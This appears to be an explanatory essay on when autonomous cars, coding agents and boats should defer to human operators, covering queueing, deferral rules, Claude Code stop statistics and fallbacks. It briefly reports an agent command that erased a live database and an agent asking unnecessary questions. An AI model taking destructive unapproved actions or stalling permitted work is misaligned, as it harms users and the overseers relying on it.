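The queue settles at 350 cars because the other 150 then make 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can answer. At that point 70% of the fleet is stopped, and the average car waits 35 minutes for each answer. Even if each car went back to asking once an hour, the queue would take about an hour and a half to clear.

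The operators in this example are as fast and accurate as ever, but they fall behind because the same unfamiliar event has reached all the cars at once. Estimates based on normal days can hide this risk. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) modelled cars joining traffic at 1,097 highway merge points in California and found that remote supervision would need over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. But *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in a country where all driving is automated. It compares an estimate of 19,072 remote drivers, based on ordinary demand, with 147,000 simultaneous requests for help.

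For comparison, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If they also took two minutes per request, they could answer 2,100 an hour, or 0.7 per car. Normal demand isn't public, so we can't tell how close it is to that limit. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to reveal how often their cars need help.

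One solution is to make the trigger depend on the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can give its own answer or send a question to human experts. They proved that the best policy is to defer when:

chance of error × loss from an error > loss from asking + expected increase in later losses

The last term includes the delay that each request causes for later ones. Suppose the chance of error is 10% and an error causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss from answering is 10. Suppose also that asking causes a loss of 5 before this delay is counted. If the queue is nearly empty, the delay might add 1, and the model should ask. If the queue is long and the delay adds 12, the model should answer by itself.

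Long queues get expensive quickly because every new request waits behind all the others. In a version where the experts finish at most one request per time step, the expected loss from clearing a queue of *b* requests is:

*c* × *b* × (*b* + 1) / (2μ)

Here *c* is the loss for each step a request waits, and μ is the chance that the experts finish a request in a given step. With *c* = 1 and μ = 1, the total loss is 55 for clearing 10 requests and 210 for clearing 20.

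This rule is sensible for the maths and medical questions in Saketos and colleagues' tests, but it could be dangerous for an agent that can do permanent damage. Their system has only two options, so when the queue is full it has to use the model's answer, however doubtful. An agent about to erase a database needs a third option, because it should not be more willing to proceed when the staff are busy.

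### When a coding agent stops

Coding agents usually have a user of their own, so queues are less of a problem. But the user may be away, or so tired of questions that they stop reading them carefully, as Claude Code's users tended to do before auto mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often Claude Code stops to ask with how often people interrupt it, using 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These were the most common reasons for each kind of stop:

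| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
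| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the last of the agent's reasons clearly involves withholding an action. Most of the others are about missing information or what the user would prefer.

The study can't show whether the stops were well judged, because an agent that asked at all the wrong moments could also ask in 16.4% of turns. Judging a stop would require knowing what the agent would have done without an answer, and whether that would have been a mistake. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* can test this, but records of ordinary work usually can't. People's interruptions aren't a reliable standard either, because people can interrupt only when they notice something. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude itself assigned the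 reasons in the table.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents could recognise these actions in advance, they could ask before every one and still ask only once in 125 actions. But the figure is uncertain because Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the agent's work, and some actions may have been part of tests. The command that erased a live database in July was supposed to compare two structures, so a classifier could easily have labelled it reversible.

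The stops come from Claude Code sessions, while the 0.8% comes from individual actions by many different agents, so these figures don't show whether the agents stopped before the irreversible actions.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. They let Claude Code run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to correct mistakes that someone can undo, but it is a poor defence against a command that finishes before the user can react.

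### Choosing a response

A trigger identifies when an agent should not simply continue, but the agent still needs something to do instead. The loss from asking now has two parts:

loss from asking = loss from interrupting someone + waiting time × loss per minute of waiting

Suppose interrupting someone always carries a loss of 5. The same loss would apply to a car at a dark traffic signal that would wait 35 minutes for an answer, as in the queue above, and to a coding agent that plans to reset a live database while its user is asleep for eight hours.

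| Response | Car at a dark signal | Agent about to reset a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5 | 20 |
| Ask and wait in place | 5 + 35 × 1 = 40 | 5 + 480 × 0.01 = 9.8 |
| Make waiting less costly, then ask | Pull over: 5 + 35 × 0.1 = 8.5 | Do other work: 5 + 480 × 0.002 ≈ 6 |

The losses are invented, but the pattern is probably common. The car should cross, while the database agent should ask and work on something else, even though the database agent faces the longer delay. If crossing were too risky, the car should pull over before asking.

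Asking a person is suitable when they know something the agent doesn't and can answer in time. But the person can be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Seven self-driving car companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

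**Gathering information** is often the best first response if the agent can find the missing fact without changing anything. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a safety classifier in the coding tool Cursor that can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gathering information is less useful when the agent has only seconds to act or is unsure what the user wants.

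Waiting without asking makes sense if the situation is likely to resolve itself and the agent is in a safe place. A warehouse robot can wait for someone to walk past, but a boat beside a burning vessel shouldn't wait there, even if it can hold its position.

An agent can sometimes replace a risky action with a reversible one. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it can move the file to another folder, provided nothing else depends on the file's location. Cursor's classifier encourages such alternatives by explaining why it blocked an action, much as auto mode does. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. A block therefore need not lead to a question for the user, but these figures don't establish that the agent's next attempt is always safer.

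An agent needs a fallback when it can neither continue nor safely stay where it is. UNISafe, for example, switches to the safest action it can find. The fallback has to suit the current situation, which may be as unfamiliar as the one that caused the halt. Several robotaxi companies program their cars to pull off the road if they lose contact with remote staff, but this works only if there is somewhere to pull off.

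*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in autonomous boats. It cites evidence that a person may need more than 20 seconds to take over a vessel, and that operators perform worse when supervising three vessels than one. A boat therefore has to do something sensible before help arrives. The system draws several short routes across open water on the camera image, and a model that processes both images and text chooses one or tells the boat to hold its position. The operator can override it immediately. In scenes with a fire, the system moved the boat further from the danger than simple rules based only on the positions of obstacles did. The tests used only 40 harbour scenes and one demonstration on the water, so they are better evidence that the idea is feasible than that it is reliable.

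The company running a fleet has options that a single agent lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls that range from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating or shutting it down. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. In the queue example, taking 400 of the 500 cars off the road early in the blackout would leave 100 cars making 400 requests an hour, which the 20 operators could answer.

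That would prevent the jam but would also leave passengers without transport during an emergency. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events might work in the short term but not permanently, because an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.
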